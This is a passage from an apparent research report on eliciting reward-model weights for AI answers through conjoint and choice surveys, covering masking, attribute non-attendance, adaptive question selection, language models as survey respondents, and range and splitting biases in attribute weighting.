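Getting suitable answers for the survey is harder than computing the part-worths, which is routine once people have chosen between answers that differ in sourcing and length. A researcher can describe the answers in words, rewrite real answers so that one attribute changes, or collect pairs that language models happened to produce.

### Descriptions, rewritten answers and natural pairs

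Most conjoint surveys describe the options in words, usually in a table with one row per attribute. For an AI answer, the entries might be "200 words", "cites sources" and "one factual error". Lee and Yang (2025) registered a plan for such a survey about whole AI services in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*. About 5,000 American adults would each make ten choices among assistants that differ in provider, performance, access conditions and monthly fee.

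Descriptions let the researcher control every attribute, including those that readers could not detect. Few people would notice a wrong boiling point for water in Denver, for example, but anyone can react to the words "one factual error". But respondents never read an answer, so their choices depend on what they imagine when they see "cites sources" or "200 words".

With rewritten answers, respondents read the kind of text that the reward model will score. A writer or a language model takes a real answer and produces different versions of it, such as one with sources or a shorter one. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) presents free software that does something similar without starting from a real answer. It sends each profile to a language model, which turns it into a text of three to five sentences. The software saves every prompt and the resulting text, because the same prompt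 may produce different text later. Its trial run, in which 55 people chose among care robots, used generated images, so the text version still needs to be tested.

Natural pairs are the most realistic material. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), people held conversations with language models, rated the responses and then reported why they preferred their favourite. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analyses 29,347 of these rated responses, from 1,396 people. But the researcher can't control the attributes in natural pairs. Sourcing and length may vary together so closely that their effects can't be separated, and the researcher can learn almost nothing about the value of an attribute that hardly varies, like coherence in HelpSteer2.

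What a weight means also depends on whether respondents see descriptions of answers or rewritten answers. If a description tells them about an error, the weight measures how much they care about accuracy. If the error is hidden in the text, they can judge only how accurate the answer seems, and the weight measures how much they care about that. A reward model's accuracy scorer is supposed to catch real errors, so descriptions may be the better source for its weight. Rewritten answers are probably better for tone and length, which readers experience directly.

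### Adding sources adds words

Researchers often can't change only one attribute of a text. Suppose two citations add 25 words to a 100-word answer. The sourced version is now longer, and trimming it back to 100 words would remove 25 words of content. Padding the unsourced version to match its length would make the unsourced version worse.

A balanced design solves part of the problem. The researcher writes each answer in four versions, with and without sources and at 100 and 200 words in total, and shows all four equally often. Sourced and unsourced answers then have the same average length, so the analyst can separate the two attributes. The part-worth of sourcing becomes the value of the citations minus the value of the content they displaced, which is the right quantity if the reward model's length scorer counts every word. At the 0.0027 per word estimated earlier, 25 words are worth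 only 0.07, compared with 0.99 for sources. The problem is more serious for an attribute like completeness, which may take 100 extra words to change at all.

Researchers can find out what else a rewrite changed with a manipulation check. A separate group of people reads the versions one at a time and rates each on every attribute. Sourced versions should get higher ratings for sourcing. If they also get higher ratings for accuracy, although the facts are identical, readers are treating sources as a sign of accuracy. (Rewritten pairs that pass such checks can also be used to test reward models.)

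In *Beyond the breaking point?* (2019), Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues call this kind of inference "masking", where an attribute people can see stands in for one they can't. Voters who know only a candidate's party, for example, will guess the candidate's position on health care. To find attributes free of masking, the researchers showed people profiles with four core attributes and had them guess the rest. An attribute passed if no core attribute shifted the guesses by more than 7 percentage points. Only 5 of 16 attributes passed for Senate candidates, and 18 of 38 for hotel rooms. The same test would work for AI answers, with people told that an answer cites sources and is 200 words long, then asked to guess whether it is accurate.

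In a reward model, masking can lead to double counting. If a survey leaves out accuracy, the part-worth of sourcing includes the value people place on the accuracy they infer from sources. A reward model with scorers for both would then reward accuracy twice. The survey should therefore vary every attribute that has a scorer, which could mean including many attributes.

### A survey about mental health chatbots

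One way to shorten such a list is best-worst scaling, in which people see a few attributes at a time and pick the most and least important. Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr (2026) used it in *Patient-centered communication preferences in AI-powered mental health chatbots* to cut 24 attributes, most of them from research on how clinicians communicate with patients, to six.

Each of 414 American adults saw 18 screens of four attributes and picked the most and least important attribute on each. An attribute's score is its "most" votes minus its "least" votes, divided by the number of times it appeared. Extended support after the consultation appeared 1,242 times and got 869 "most" and 68 "least" votes, for a score of 0.64. The use of medical jargon had the lowest score, at −0.80. Respondents can't mark every attribute as important, as they could with importance ratings. But each screen showed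 attributes from only one of three categories, so scores from different categories aren't comparable.

A choice experiment tested the top two attributes in each category with 268 other adults, who each chose between two chatbot descriptions eight times. The table lists the results in order of part-worth.

| Attribute | Lower level | Higher level | Best-worst score | Part-worth (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
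| Attentiveness and listening | No user reference | Reflective listening | 0.36 | 1.26 (0.18) |
| Symptom assessment | Basic screening | Multi-symptom evaluation | 0.44 | 1.25 (0.19) |
| Community-based assistance | No support contacts | Direct contact with health community | 0.25 | 1.09 (0.17) |
| Extended support | One-time interaction | Ongoing follow-ups | 0.64 | 0.87 (0.16) |
| Explanation about medicine | Brief overview | Detailed explanation | 0.46 | 0.83 (0.15) |
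| Scope of help | Low | High | 0.24 | 0.62 (0.13) |

Reflective listening, or restating what the user said before offering guidance, was worth about twice as much as a broad scope of help. Within two of the three categories, the order of the attributes reversed between the two studies. For example, extended support easily beat community assistance in the best-worst task but had a lower part-worth. Given the standard errors, these reversals may be noise. They could also occur because a part-worth measures the step between two particular levels of an attribute, while the best-worst task measures the attribute's general importance.

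Six attributes with two levels each make 64 profiles and 2,016 possible pairs, of which Angermayr and colleagues used 24, in three blocks of eight. They first ran a pilot with 150 people to get rough part-worths. They then used software to search for a set of pairs that would make the final estimates as precise as possible, excluding any pair in which one chatbot was at least as good as the other on every attribute. The resulting pairs had predicted splits close to 50/50. Even splits are informative because, for a given difference in attributes, the information in a choice is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first chatbot. This product is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90/10 split, so a researcher would need nearly three times as many lopsided pairs for the same precision.

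A developer couldn't simply copy these part-worths into a reward model. The 24 attributes did not include factual accuracy, and respondents saw labels such as "high scope" without definitions, which Angermayr and colleagues acknowledge may have led to partly uninformed choices. Respondents also didn't read any chatbot messages. Reflective listening sounds appealing, but a chatbot that paraphrases its user at the start of every reply could become tiresome.

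### The Moral Machine

The best-known conjoint survey about machine behaviour is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors see pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and choose who should die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 scenarios, which varied nine attributes, including the number of people at risk and their age, gender, fitness and social status.

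Awad and colleagues estimated an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each attribute. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, with a standard error of 0.08 points. Grouped by preference, the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents formed three clusters, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Visitors had chosen to take part, so the tens of millions of decisions were not a representative sample of any population.

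A much smaller survey showed a different problem, which is that forced choices can hide a preference for equal treatment. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain similar questions. When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but when others could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9% did. In a follow-up with different wording, most people again wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, but 53.1% wanted to spare people who obey the law over those who break it.

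A forced choice shows how people break a tie, but not whether they want the attribute to count at all. If people had to choose between an AI answer tailored to the user's apparent gender and one tailored to the opposite gender, they would reveal some preference, even if most wanted the model to ignore gender. An "equally good" button would help detect this. The "None" option in Lee and Yang's survey instead measures whether any of the assistants is worth using. Angermayr and colleagues offered neither option.

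### How many attributes, tasks and people?

More attributes reduce masking but make the survey harder, and tired respondents may take shortcuts, which survey researchers call satisficing. Bansak and colleagues found filler attributes that were free of masking, so they could add them to a survey and measure satisficing alone. In their Senate survey, each person judged 15 pairs of candidates, described by the four core attributes and up to 35 fillers, such as the name of a famous relative. With no fillers, sharing the respondent's party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 19.8 percentage points. The effect never fell below 14.7 points, however many fillers they added.

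Those fillers were easy to skip because they were irrelevant. The hotel survey used fillers that people might care about, such as pillow material, and the effects fell by more than half.

| Core attribute of the hotel room | Effect with no fillers | Effect with 18 fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Free instead of paid internet | 30.3 points | 13.1 points |
| Ocean instead of mountain view | 17.5 points | 8.2 points |
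| King bed and small couch instead of queen bed and large couch | 9.8 points | 3.7 points |

Free internet was worth 1.7 times as much as an ocean view when the survey had no fillers, and 1.6 times as much when it had 18. If all the estimates shrink by about the same factor, the shrinkage does little harm when only their ratios matter.

Respondents can also make many choices in one survey. In *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* (2018), Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues gave respondents up to 30 tasks and found only a limited decline in response quality.

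These findings come from tables that take seconds to scan, whereas thirty pairs of 200-word AI answers (12,000 words) would take 50 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Eight pairs would take about 13 minutes, so a survey with full texts will probably have to be closer in length to the mental health study than to the 30-task experiment. Brauner's software allows at most six attributes, on the grounds that fatigue rises sharply beyond that. The hotel results suggest that this limit is too cautious for tables, but it may be sensible for texts, where respondents have to find the attributes themselves.

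For sample size, many researchers use a rule of thumb by Johnson and Orme:

$$N > \frac{500\,c}{t\,a},$$

where $t$ is the number of tasks per person, $a$ the number of options per task and $c$ usually the largest number of levels on any attribute. The rule makes each level appear at least 500 times. With eight tasks, two options and two levels, it requires 63 people. Angermayr and colleagues had 268, more than four times the minimum. Even so, if the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of reflective listening to scope of help runs from about 1.2 to 3.3. To pin that ratio down to within 20% or so would take about 1,700 people. The rule is therefore a poor guide for anyone who wants to use the ratios as reward weights.

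### Choosing the next question

A survey can get more information from each choice by adapting to the respondent. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) introduces a method called AMPLe, which assumes that a user's weights are non-negative and sum to one. The method keeps a probability distribution over all such weights and repeatedly updates it.

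Suppose a user cares only about completeness and brevity, with a weight of $w$ on completeness and $1-w$ on brevity. At the start, every value of $w$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The program selects the pair of answers whose outcome is hardest to predict. In this case, one answer scores one point higher on completeness and the other scores one point higher on brevity. The user should pick the more complete answer if $w$ is above 0.5, which has a probability of 50%.

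Suppose the user picks the more complete answer. The program multiplies the probability of every $w$ that fits this choice by $1-\gamma$ and that of every other $w$ by $\gamma$, then rescales. With $\gamma = 0.2$, values above 0.5 then have 80% of the probability. The new halfway point is 0.69, so the next pair should set a 2.2-point lead on brevity against a 1-point lead on completeness. If the user then picks the briefer answer, 48% of the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.69, and the program's best guess is in that range.

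Setting $\gamma$ above zero prevents one careless click from permanently ruling out the user's true weights. Oh and colleagues also show that updating with an ordinary logit formula may never converge on the true weights, because it can pull the estimate towards giving one attribute all the weight.

The tests of AMPLe used simulated users, whose choices a computer generated from known weights. Answers personalised with AMPLe's estimates won 75.7% of the time against answers personalised using the same updating rule but randomly chosen pairs. With the ordinary logit update, selecting pairs carefully didn't help, and won only 47.6% of the time against random selection. For four attributes, AMPLe needed about 20 questions if the user never made a mistake and about 40 if the user sometimes did. That is a lot of reading for a real person, and real people's weights may also change from one prompt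 to the next.

With adaptive selection, the pairs a person sees depend on their earlier choices, so levels no longer appear at random and a simple difference in means doesn't give a valid AMCE. The analyst has to rely on a model of how people choose instead.

In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) select both a pair of answers and the attribute on which to compare them. A labeller might judge which of two answers is more honest, for example. Naming the attribute also tells labellers what to attend to. The method favours queries likely to change the language model in training. Suppose the model prefers answer A with a probability of 0.9. Asking about helpfulness is of little use if a labeller would almost certainly find A more helpful too, but harmlessness is worth asking about if the labeller would probably find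 A more harmful. A second factor lowers the score of queries that resemble earlier ones on the same attribute.

Vu and colleagues gave each method 1,800 labels, spread over six rounds. Their own method achieved the highest average reward in all nine combinations of three language models and three data sets. The gains ranged from substantial (10.72 against 9.37 for random queries, with one model and two attributes) to negligible (69.55 against 69.46, with the same model and five attributes). Leaving out pairs on which the attributes disagreed lowered the average reward every time. A weight survey needs such pairs, like the two answers about boiling water, even more. But Vu and colleagues gave every attribute equal weight in training, so their queries improved the model's performance on each attribute but gave no information about how much each should count. They also used reward models in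 place of human labellers.

### Language models as respondents

Surveying people is slow and expensive, so researchers have also tried replacing them with language models. Hung and colleagues used five language models to repeat six published political conjoint studies, which included 13 experimental set-ups. Each simulated respondent had the demographic profile of a real respondent and, where the records allowed, saw the same options as that person.

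The models did well on the simplest test, choosing each attribute level about as often as people had in every set-up. They also usually got the direction of the effects right, but often got the sizes wrong. Typical errors were above 5 percentage points, which is about as large as the median effect in well-known conjoint studies. No model matched individual people's choices well enough to pass the test Hung and colleagues had set in advance, and results for subgroups were less reliable than those for whole samples. Switching language models often changed the estimates by more than sampling error.

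The models may also have had an unfair advantage, because the original results were already published and could have been in their training data. But Hung and colleagues deliberately used cheap, fast models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so newer models might do better. The size of a reward weight matters as much as its direction, and weights taken from simulated respondents would partly reflect the language model's own preferences. Language models may also answer surveys meant for people. Angermayr and colleagues used attention checks but did nothing to verify that their online participants were human.

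A safer use of a language model is to have it make a first guess, which real people's choices then correct. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) does this for travel choices. Before a traveller makes any choices, a language model reads a short profile and estimates, among other things, how many Swiss francs the person would pay to save an hour. In a survey of AI answers, such guesses could replace the equal probabilities at the start of an adaptive questionnaire, or the pilot study that a fixed design needs. A bad guess would make the survey less efficient, but people's choices would still determine the weights as long as the survey collected enough of them.

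## Do people weigh every attribute they are shown?

Even in a well-designed survey, respondents may ignore one or more of the attributes they are shown. This is called attribute non-attendance, and eye-tracking suggests that it is common. *A Formal Test for Attribute Attendance in Conjoint Experiments*, which introduces software to test for it, cites a study in which Jenke and colleagues tracked the eyes of 122 people as they chose between political candidates with 11 attributes each. People looked at only 45% to 71% of the cells in the tables. The standard logit model assumes that people weigh every attribute in every choice.

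### Why people ignore attributes

Someone who ignores sources when choosing between AI answers may not care about them, or may care but not enough to check citations for a survey. People may also ignore an attribute because its levels are too close together. Hardly anyone would weigh length if the two answers had 190 and 200 words, but the same people might object to 2,000.

These causes affect the weights differently. Colombo, Hanley and Christie (2011), in *What are the consequences of ignoring attributes in choice experiments?*, warn that analysts will undervalue an attribute if they overlook that respondents ignored it to save effort. Hess (2014), in *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, suspects that narrow ranges explain much of the apparent indifference to attributes like price and travel time. He finds real indifference more plausible for yes-or-no features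 such as free wifi.

### What it does to the weights

In the earlier example, 73% of people chose the sourced answer over the unsourced one, which gave sourcing a part-worth of 0.99. Suppose 30% of them ignored sourcing and split evenly between the two answers. For the overall share to be 73%, the other 70% must have chosen the sourced answer 82.9% of the time, which gives a part-worth of 1.58.

The right number for a reward model depends on why the 30% ignored sources. If they don't care about sources, their part-worth is zero, and the average over everyone is 0.7 × 1.58 = 1.10. If they were saving effort and would otherwise care as much as everyone else, the right number is 1.58. The pooled estimate of 0.99 is too low in both cases.

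If everyone paid attention to length, its part-worth is still 0.41, so the people who noticed sourcing value it 3.9 times as much as length, compared with 2.5 times under the pooled weights. Assuming that every extra word adds the same amount, an answer would have to be about 370 words longer to make up for missing sources under the pooled weights, and about 580 words longer under the weights of the people who noticed sources.

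The ratio changes much less if the 30% ignored both attributes and clicked at random. Length would then have a part-worth of 0.59 among the other 70%, and sourcing would be worth 2.7 times as much. Respondents who click at random therefore distort reward weights less than those who read selectively.

### Asking people what they ignored

The simplest remedy is to ask people afterwards which attributes they ignored, then set their part-worths for those attributes to zero. Hess checked such answers in a survey of 916 rail travellers. Each traveller chose eight times among three trains that differed in fare, travel time and three yes-or-no features. Only 24% said they had considered all three features, and about 66% said they had ignored the wifi. Hess then estimated each feature's part-worth separately for people who said they had considered it and those who said they had ignored it.

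| Feature | Part-worth among people who said they considered it | Part-worth among people who said they ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved seat | 1.14 | 0.22 |
| Free wifi | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Flexible ticket | 0.86 | 0.27 |

Every figure in the last column is significantly above zero. People who said they ignored the wifi would still pay about £1 for it, compared with £5 for the others. The average part-worth of wifi across all travellers is 0.48. Setting it to zero for those who said they ignored wifi would reduce the average to 0.32.

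The reasons people give help explain the mismatch. *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments* distinguishes people who ignored an attribute because it made no difference to them from people who wanted to simplify the task. The second group had not ignored the attribute completely. Another group ignored attributes as a kind of protest, and their choices revealed essentially nothing about their preferences. A survey should therefore ask people which attributes they ignored and why.

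Some researchers shrink the part-worths of attributes that people say they ignored, instead of setting them to zero. *Joint use of attribute importance rankings and non-attendance data in choice experiments* (Chalak, Abiad and Balcombe, 2016) did this in a survey about shawarma sandwiches in Beirut. The survey also asked people to rank the attributes by importance, and using the rankings together with the reports of ignored attributes worked better than using either alone. The paper mentions earlier eye-tracking research in which people looked at an attribute for about as long whether or not they later said they had ignored it. Colombo and colleagues added a "sometimes considered" option to a survey on British wildlife policy, and their estimates changed significantly when they recoded "sometimes" as "never".

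In Hess's survey, allowing for ignored features barely changed the value of travel time, from £8.69 to £8.70 per hour. Each traveller then made six more choices without the features they said they had ignored, and Hess found no systematic change in how they valued the rest. He recommends including every attribute that may be relevant, as long as the survey doesn't become a burden.

### Inferring it from the choices

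Researchers can also look for inattention in the choices themselves. They usually fit a latent class model, in which they fix each group's part-worths at zero for the attributes it ignores. An attribute's part-worths are the same in every group that uses it. With sourcing and length, there are four possible groups: people who use both attributes, only sourcing, only length, or neither. Six attributes would allow 64 groups, so analysts often use far fewer.

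For sourcing alone, the probability of a person's sequence of choices $y$ is

$$P(y) = \pi\, P(y \mid \beta_S) + (1-\pi)\, P(y \mid \beta_S = 0),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of people who pay attention to sources. In the example, the best-fitting values of $\pi$ and $\beta_S$ are 0.7 and 1.58. Someone who picks the sourced answer in all six of their sourcing pairs then has a 2% chance of having ignored sources, and someone who picks it in three of six has a 70% chance.

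But a person who cares a little about sources might also pick the sourced answer in three of six choices. With a part-worth of 0.2, a person picks it 55% of the time, and it takes nearly 800 choices to tell 55% reliably from 50%. Hess, Stathopoulos and Campbell (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that models with fixed zeros count many such people as inattentive. They re-ran the analysis in three case studies and estimated the second group's part-worths instead of fixing them at zero. The data clearly rejected the fixed zeros, and the results suggested that rates of non-attendance may be much lower than the standard model implies, or even zero.

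This dispute makes little difference to a developer who wants the average person's weights. If the 30% had a part-worth of 0.2 instead of zero, the others' part-worth would be 1.43 and the average would be 1.06, close to the earlier 1.10. The choice between 1.10 and 1.58 matters more, and it depends on whether people are indifferent or saving effort. The latent class model can't distinguish these cases, because both produce the same choices.

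Short surveys also give latent class models of attention too little data. *A Formal Test for Attribute Attendance* estimates that these models typically need at least twenty choices per person, and a survey that long may itself make people inattentive. The software instead tests each level across the whole sample. It repeatedly redraws at random which profiles have the level, following the survey's own rules. If the real assignment predicts choices no better than the redrawn ones, there is no sign that people used the level. In a well-known survey about immigrants, the test found signs that people used 36 of the 50 levels. This test can't distinguish inattention from a very weak preference either.

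### How far the corrections move the results

Economists mostly report willingness to pay, which is an attribute's part-worth divided by the part-worth of price. When some people ignore price, its part-worth shrinks, and dividing by this smaller number makes the other attributes look more valuable.

*Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) summarises three reviews of the problem. One, by Lew and Whitehead, found ten articles with a clean comparison, which showed that estimated willingness to pay is too high if the analyst ignores non-attendance. Another, by Gonçalves and colleagues, covered 20 environmental studies. In 45% of them, correcting for non-attendance improved the model's fit and cut estimated willingness to pay by about half, while 20% had mixed results and another 20% found no difference.

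The reviews disagree about how many people ignore the cost. Gonçalves and colleagues give a range of 60% to 90%. Petrolia and Hwang, who reviewed 32 articles, report an average of 30% and a range of 0% to 78%. They also found that an average of 47% of respondents used every attribute. These figures vary too much to justify applying a rate from another field to surveys about AI answers.

Few researchers correct for non-attendance. Hindsley and colleagues found 70 articles from 2021 to 2025, in six leading environmental economics journals, with data that would support a correction. Of these, 48 never mentioned non-attendance, 9 only mentioned it, 8 addressed it in a robustness check and 5 included it in their analysis. Only two made it a main part of the analysis.

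Hindsley and colleagues then re-analysed two data sets. They used a simple model with two groups of respondents, one that weighs every attribute and one that gives every attribute zero weight. In the first data set, 906 Florida residents had chosen between current conditions in Sarasota Bay and plans to restore it for a one-time tax. The model put about a quarter of them in the second group. Estimated willingness to pay fell by 15% to 20%, for example from $124 to $101 for an extra ecological park. Correcting for what respondents said they had ignored did not change the estimates.

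The second data set covered 485 anglers choosing between charter fishing trips, and the model classed 45% of them as inattentive. This time, the correction raised willingness to pay for a captain with a known reputation from $372 to $513, but lowered it for a full-day rather than a half-day trip from $424 to $338. This reversed the order of the two attributes, but the new order is far from certain because each corrected figure has a standard error of about $80.

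A survey of AI answers would probably have no price, so the ratios between the other attributes matter more. In the Sarasota data, the corrected part-worths imply that the ratios among the five environmental attributes changed by at most about 7%, because most of the correction was to the tax. But the ratio of a known captain to a full-day trip rose by more than 70%. Both re-analyses also assume that everyone in the attentive group has the same tastes, so Hess and colleagues' objection applies to them. Hindsley and colleagues recommend richer models where this is a concern and present their own model as a first step.

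Correcting for attributes that people ignore (non-attendance) can change the weights a lot without making the model much better at predicting choices. Yangui, Akaichi and Gil (2025), in *Investigating the Effect of Attribute Non‐Attendance in Different Elicitation Formats*, found that using people's own reports of what they ignored improved the fit and significantly changed willingness to pay, but did not substantially improve prediction. Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz (2023), in *When Zeros Count*, are more positive about corrections. They found non-attendance in all ten applications they examined, including high-stakes purchases. In a 2022 version of the paper, Yegoryan and colleagues reported that failing to account for it often worsened predictions on new data.

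In the sourcing example, two models with different weights make nearly the same predictions. The first gives everyone a part-worth of 0.99 for sourcing, while the second gives some people 1.58 and the rest zero. Both predict that 73% will choose the sourced answer. For a short sourced answer against a long unsourced one, they predict 64% and 65%. Yet sourcing is worth 2.5 times as much as length in the first model and 3.9 times as much in the second. Accurate predictions of survey choices are therefore weak evidence that the weights are right.

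### Inattention to AI answers

Inattention also affects the comparisons that developers already collect for reward models. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each user is when comparing two AI answers, so that developers can filter out careless feedback. It suggests that attention may drop when answers are long and detailed. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) argues that when judging takes effort, the resulting distortion varies with how hard each pair is to judge. It also argues that developers can't identify this distortion from passively collected labels.

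Accuracy is probably the attribute most at risk of being ignored, since finding a factual error may require looking something up. If accuracy got a low weight in a survey that showed full texts, the effort of checking facts would be a more likely explanation than indifference.

More labels of the same kind wouldn't separate attention from preference, so researchers have to change what people see or what they attend to. In the theoretical model of *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), an analyst can separate the two by observing choices with the attributes shown one at a time. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu keep all the attributes in view and tell people which ones to focus on.

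### Telling people where to look

Merker and colleagues study robots whose reward is a weighted sum of attributes, as in a decomposed reward model. In one of their tasks, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. A human teacher first demonstrates the movement, but may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget to keep it away from the person, which gives the robot a misleading weight for that distance.

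The robot then shows people pairs of movements and asks which they prefer. Merker and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula with an extra number, $b_i$, for the attention a person pays to attribute $i$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i b_i w_i (s_{iA} - s_{iB})}}.$$

Here $s_{iA}$ is movement A's score on attribute $i$, and $w_i$ is that attribute's weight. When $b_i$ is zero, the attribute does not affect the choice, however much the person cares about it.

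Choices depend only on the product $b_i w_i$, so they can't show whether a person cares little about an attribute or attends little to it. Merker and colleagues don't estimate $b_i$ but assume that people attend equally to every attribute unless the robot names one, in which case they attend fully to that one and ignore the others. The instruction says that the robot is uncertain about, for example, the distance to the laptop, and adds, "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories."

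They also give the robot different starting beliefs, which they call an informed prior. A method from their earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), detects which attributes the demonstrations taught badly. The informed prior keeps the estimated weights for well-taught attributes and treats all weights for badly taught ones as equally plausible. It pulls the weights of irrelevant attributes, such as the distance to an apple on the table, towards zero. Ten votes by GPT-5.2 on each attribute determine which ones are irrelevant. The robot always asks the question expected to teach it the most, so it now picks movements that differ on the badly taught attributes.

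Merker and colleagues first tested this with simulated people in two scenes, each with four relevant attributes and four distractors. They used the learned weights to pick the 20 best movements from a test set, then scored those movements with the true weights. Across 20 set-ups, movements picked using the informed prior scored on average 13.0% higher than those picked using the standard method after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one set-up.

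The instruction to focus worked less well in the simulation. When the demonstrations had taught one attribute badly, adding the instruction to the informed prior helped at first, but the score later declined. With the standard prior, the same kind of questions produced worse results with the instruction than without it. The simulated people considered only the named attributes when answering, so the robot learned about those but not how to balance them against the rest. Because the method limits the overall size of the weights, increasing the weight on a named attribute also shrank the others.

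Twelve people then took part in a user study with the coffee task. Merker and colleagues told them the robot's four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, avoid the laptop, and avoid the person. The study had four conditions, which used either the standard or the informed prior, each with and without the instruction. Before each condition, participants watched three examples of good movements. They then answered ten questions about a robot that had learned the laptop objective badly and ten about one that had learned the person objective badly.

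Both the informed prior and the instruction significantly improved the learned rewards, by about the same amount, and the two together worked better than either alone. The instruction also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but participants did not significantly prefer it. One liked getting a cue about what to look at, while another "liked balancing the [features]" personally.

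This is good evidence that directing attention helps people communicate objectives they already have. But Merker and colleagues supplied the objectives, so the study can't show whether the instruction would recover participants' own weights or change them.

### Measuring a weight or creating one

Food research suggests that attention changes how people weigh attributes. *Focusing on Future Consequences Enhances Self-Controlled Dietary Choices* reports that people chose healthy food more often when told to focus on health consequences. Such shifts can also happen without instruction. According to *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, hungry people pay more attention to taste and give it more weight in their choices.

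A preference that appears only when people pay attention can still be real. *Online Consumers' Attribute Non-Attendance Behavior* (2020) examined what happens when shoppers learn about the labels that certify a website's security and privacy. A model in which the information changed how many shoppers paid attention to an attribute fitted the data better than one in which it changed how much they valued it. Presumably, many already cared about security but didn't know what the label meant.

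An instruction can therefore help to show whether respondents ignore an attribute to save effort or because they don't care about it. A researcher could ask a random half of respondents to check the facts in each answer and give the other half no such request. If the part-worth of accuracy is near zero without the request and large with it, the people who ignored accuracy were probably not indifferent to it. However, some respondents who get the request may weigh accuracy only because they think the researcher wants them to. *Evidence accumulation, not ‘self-control’, explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice* describes a precaution against this in food experiments. Participants had to focus on taste or health, but the researchers told them to follow their own preferences regardless, and they knew they would receive the outcome of one of their choices.

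The size of the weight is harder to trust. If an instruction made people react twice as strongly to sources as they would after an ordinary careful reading, the estimated part-worth would be 3.15 instead of 1.58, and their choices would look the same as those of people who do care that much. One of Merker and colleagues' participants wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named attribute over the others, and that priority is what a survey of reward weights is meant to measure.

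To get the ratios, a researcher would do better to make every attribute easy to notice than to single one out. For example, the researcher could mark factual errors in the text and ask people to consider the whole answer. Like a survey that describes the answers in words, this would measure the weights of unusually well-informed readers. That suits accuracy better than tone, because if people notice an answer's tone only when a researcher points it out, the tone probably does little for them in ordinary use.

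## Do the weights change with how the question is put?

Telling respondents to check the facts is one way a questionnaire can change their weights. Decision researchers have found since the 1970s that weights also depend on the range of levels in the question, how finely the researcher divides the attributes, and whether people answer by choosing, rating or filling in a number.

### Wider ranges and longer lists

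Suppose one questionnaire asks how important length is for answers of 50 to 200 words, and another for answers of 50 to 350 words. If people value every extra word equally, the weight should double. People adjust their weights far less than that. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) varied the ranges and found too small an adjustment with both methods it tested. On an index where 0 is no adjustment and 1 is full adjustment, the results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

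At 0.34, the weight for length would rise by about a third instead of doubling. A developer who divided the weight by the range to get a weight per word would get a figure a third lower than from the first questionnaire, even though respondents' preferences hadn't changed.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking people for weights. Direct importance weights, which resemble the points in HealthBench, did not change with the range. The other two methods mention the levels explicitly. In swing weighting, people state how much it would be worth to move an attribute from its worst level to its best. In trade-off weighting, they state how much of one attribute they would give up for more of another. The index ran from 0.12 to 0.78 across Fischer's measurements, so none showed the full adjustment.

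People who rate importance may have their own plausible range in mind and ignore the one in the question. That would be reasonable, but the developer wouldn't know which range the rating refers to. Von Nitzsch and Weber also found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than the others. The bias was smaller when they recovered the weights by regression than when people stated ratios directly. Conjoint surveys also use regression, so they should have less of this problem than importance ratings, but they probably still have some.

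Dividing an attribute into parts has a similar effect. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight the attributes of three objectives, using three, four, five or six attributes in total. Objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight. Again, the bias was somewhat smaller for methods that derive weights from judgments of whole options.

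Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) offer an explanation in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. People start by giving every item equal weight, then adjust towards what they really think, but stop too early. A simple version for a list of $n$ items is

$$\hat{w}_i = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{n} + \lambda\, w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight a person really gives item $i$, $\hat{w}_i$ is the weight they state, and $\lambda$ is how far they adjust, from 0 to 1.

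Suppose accuracy should get 60% of the weight, completeness 30% and tone 10%, and people adjust halfway from an equal split ($\lambda = 0.5$). On a list of three items, tone gets 22% and accuracy 47%. If the researcher replaces tone with warmth, politeness, formality and humour, those four items together get 38%, the same as accuracy. To correct for this, the researcher can show each list to a random half of the respondents, use the formula to calculate $\lambda$ from the 17-point jump in tone's total, and work back to 60%, 30% and 10%.

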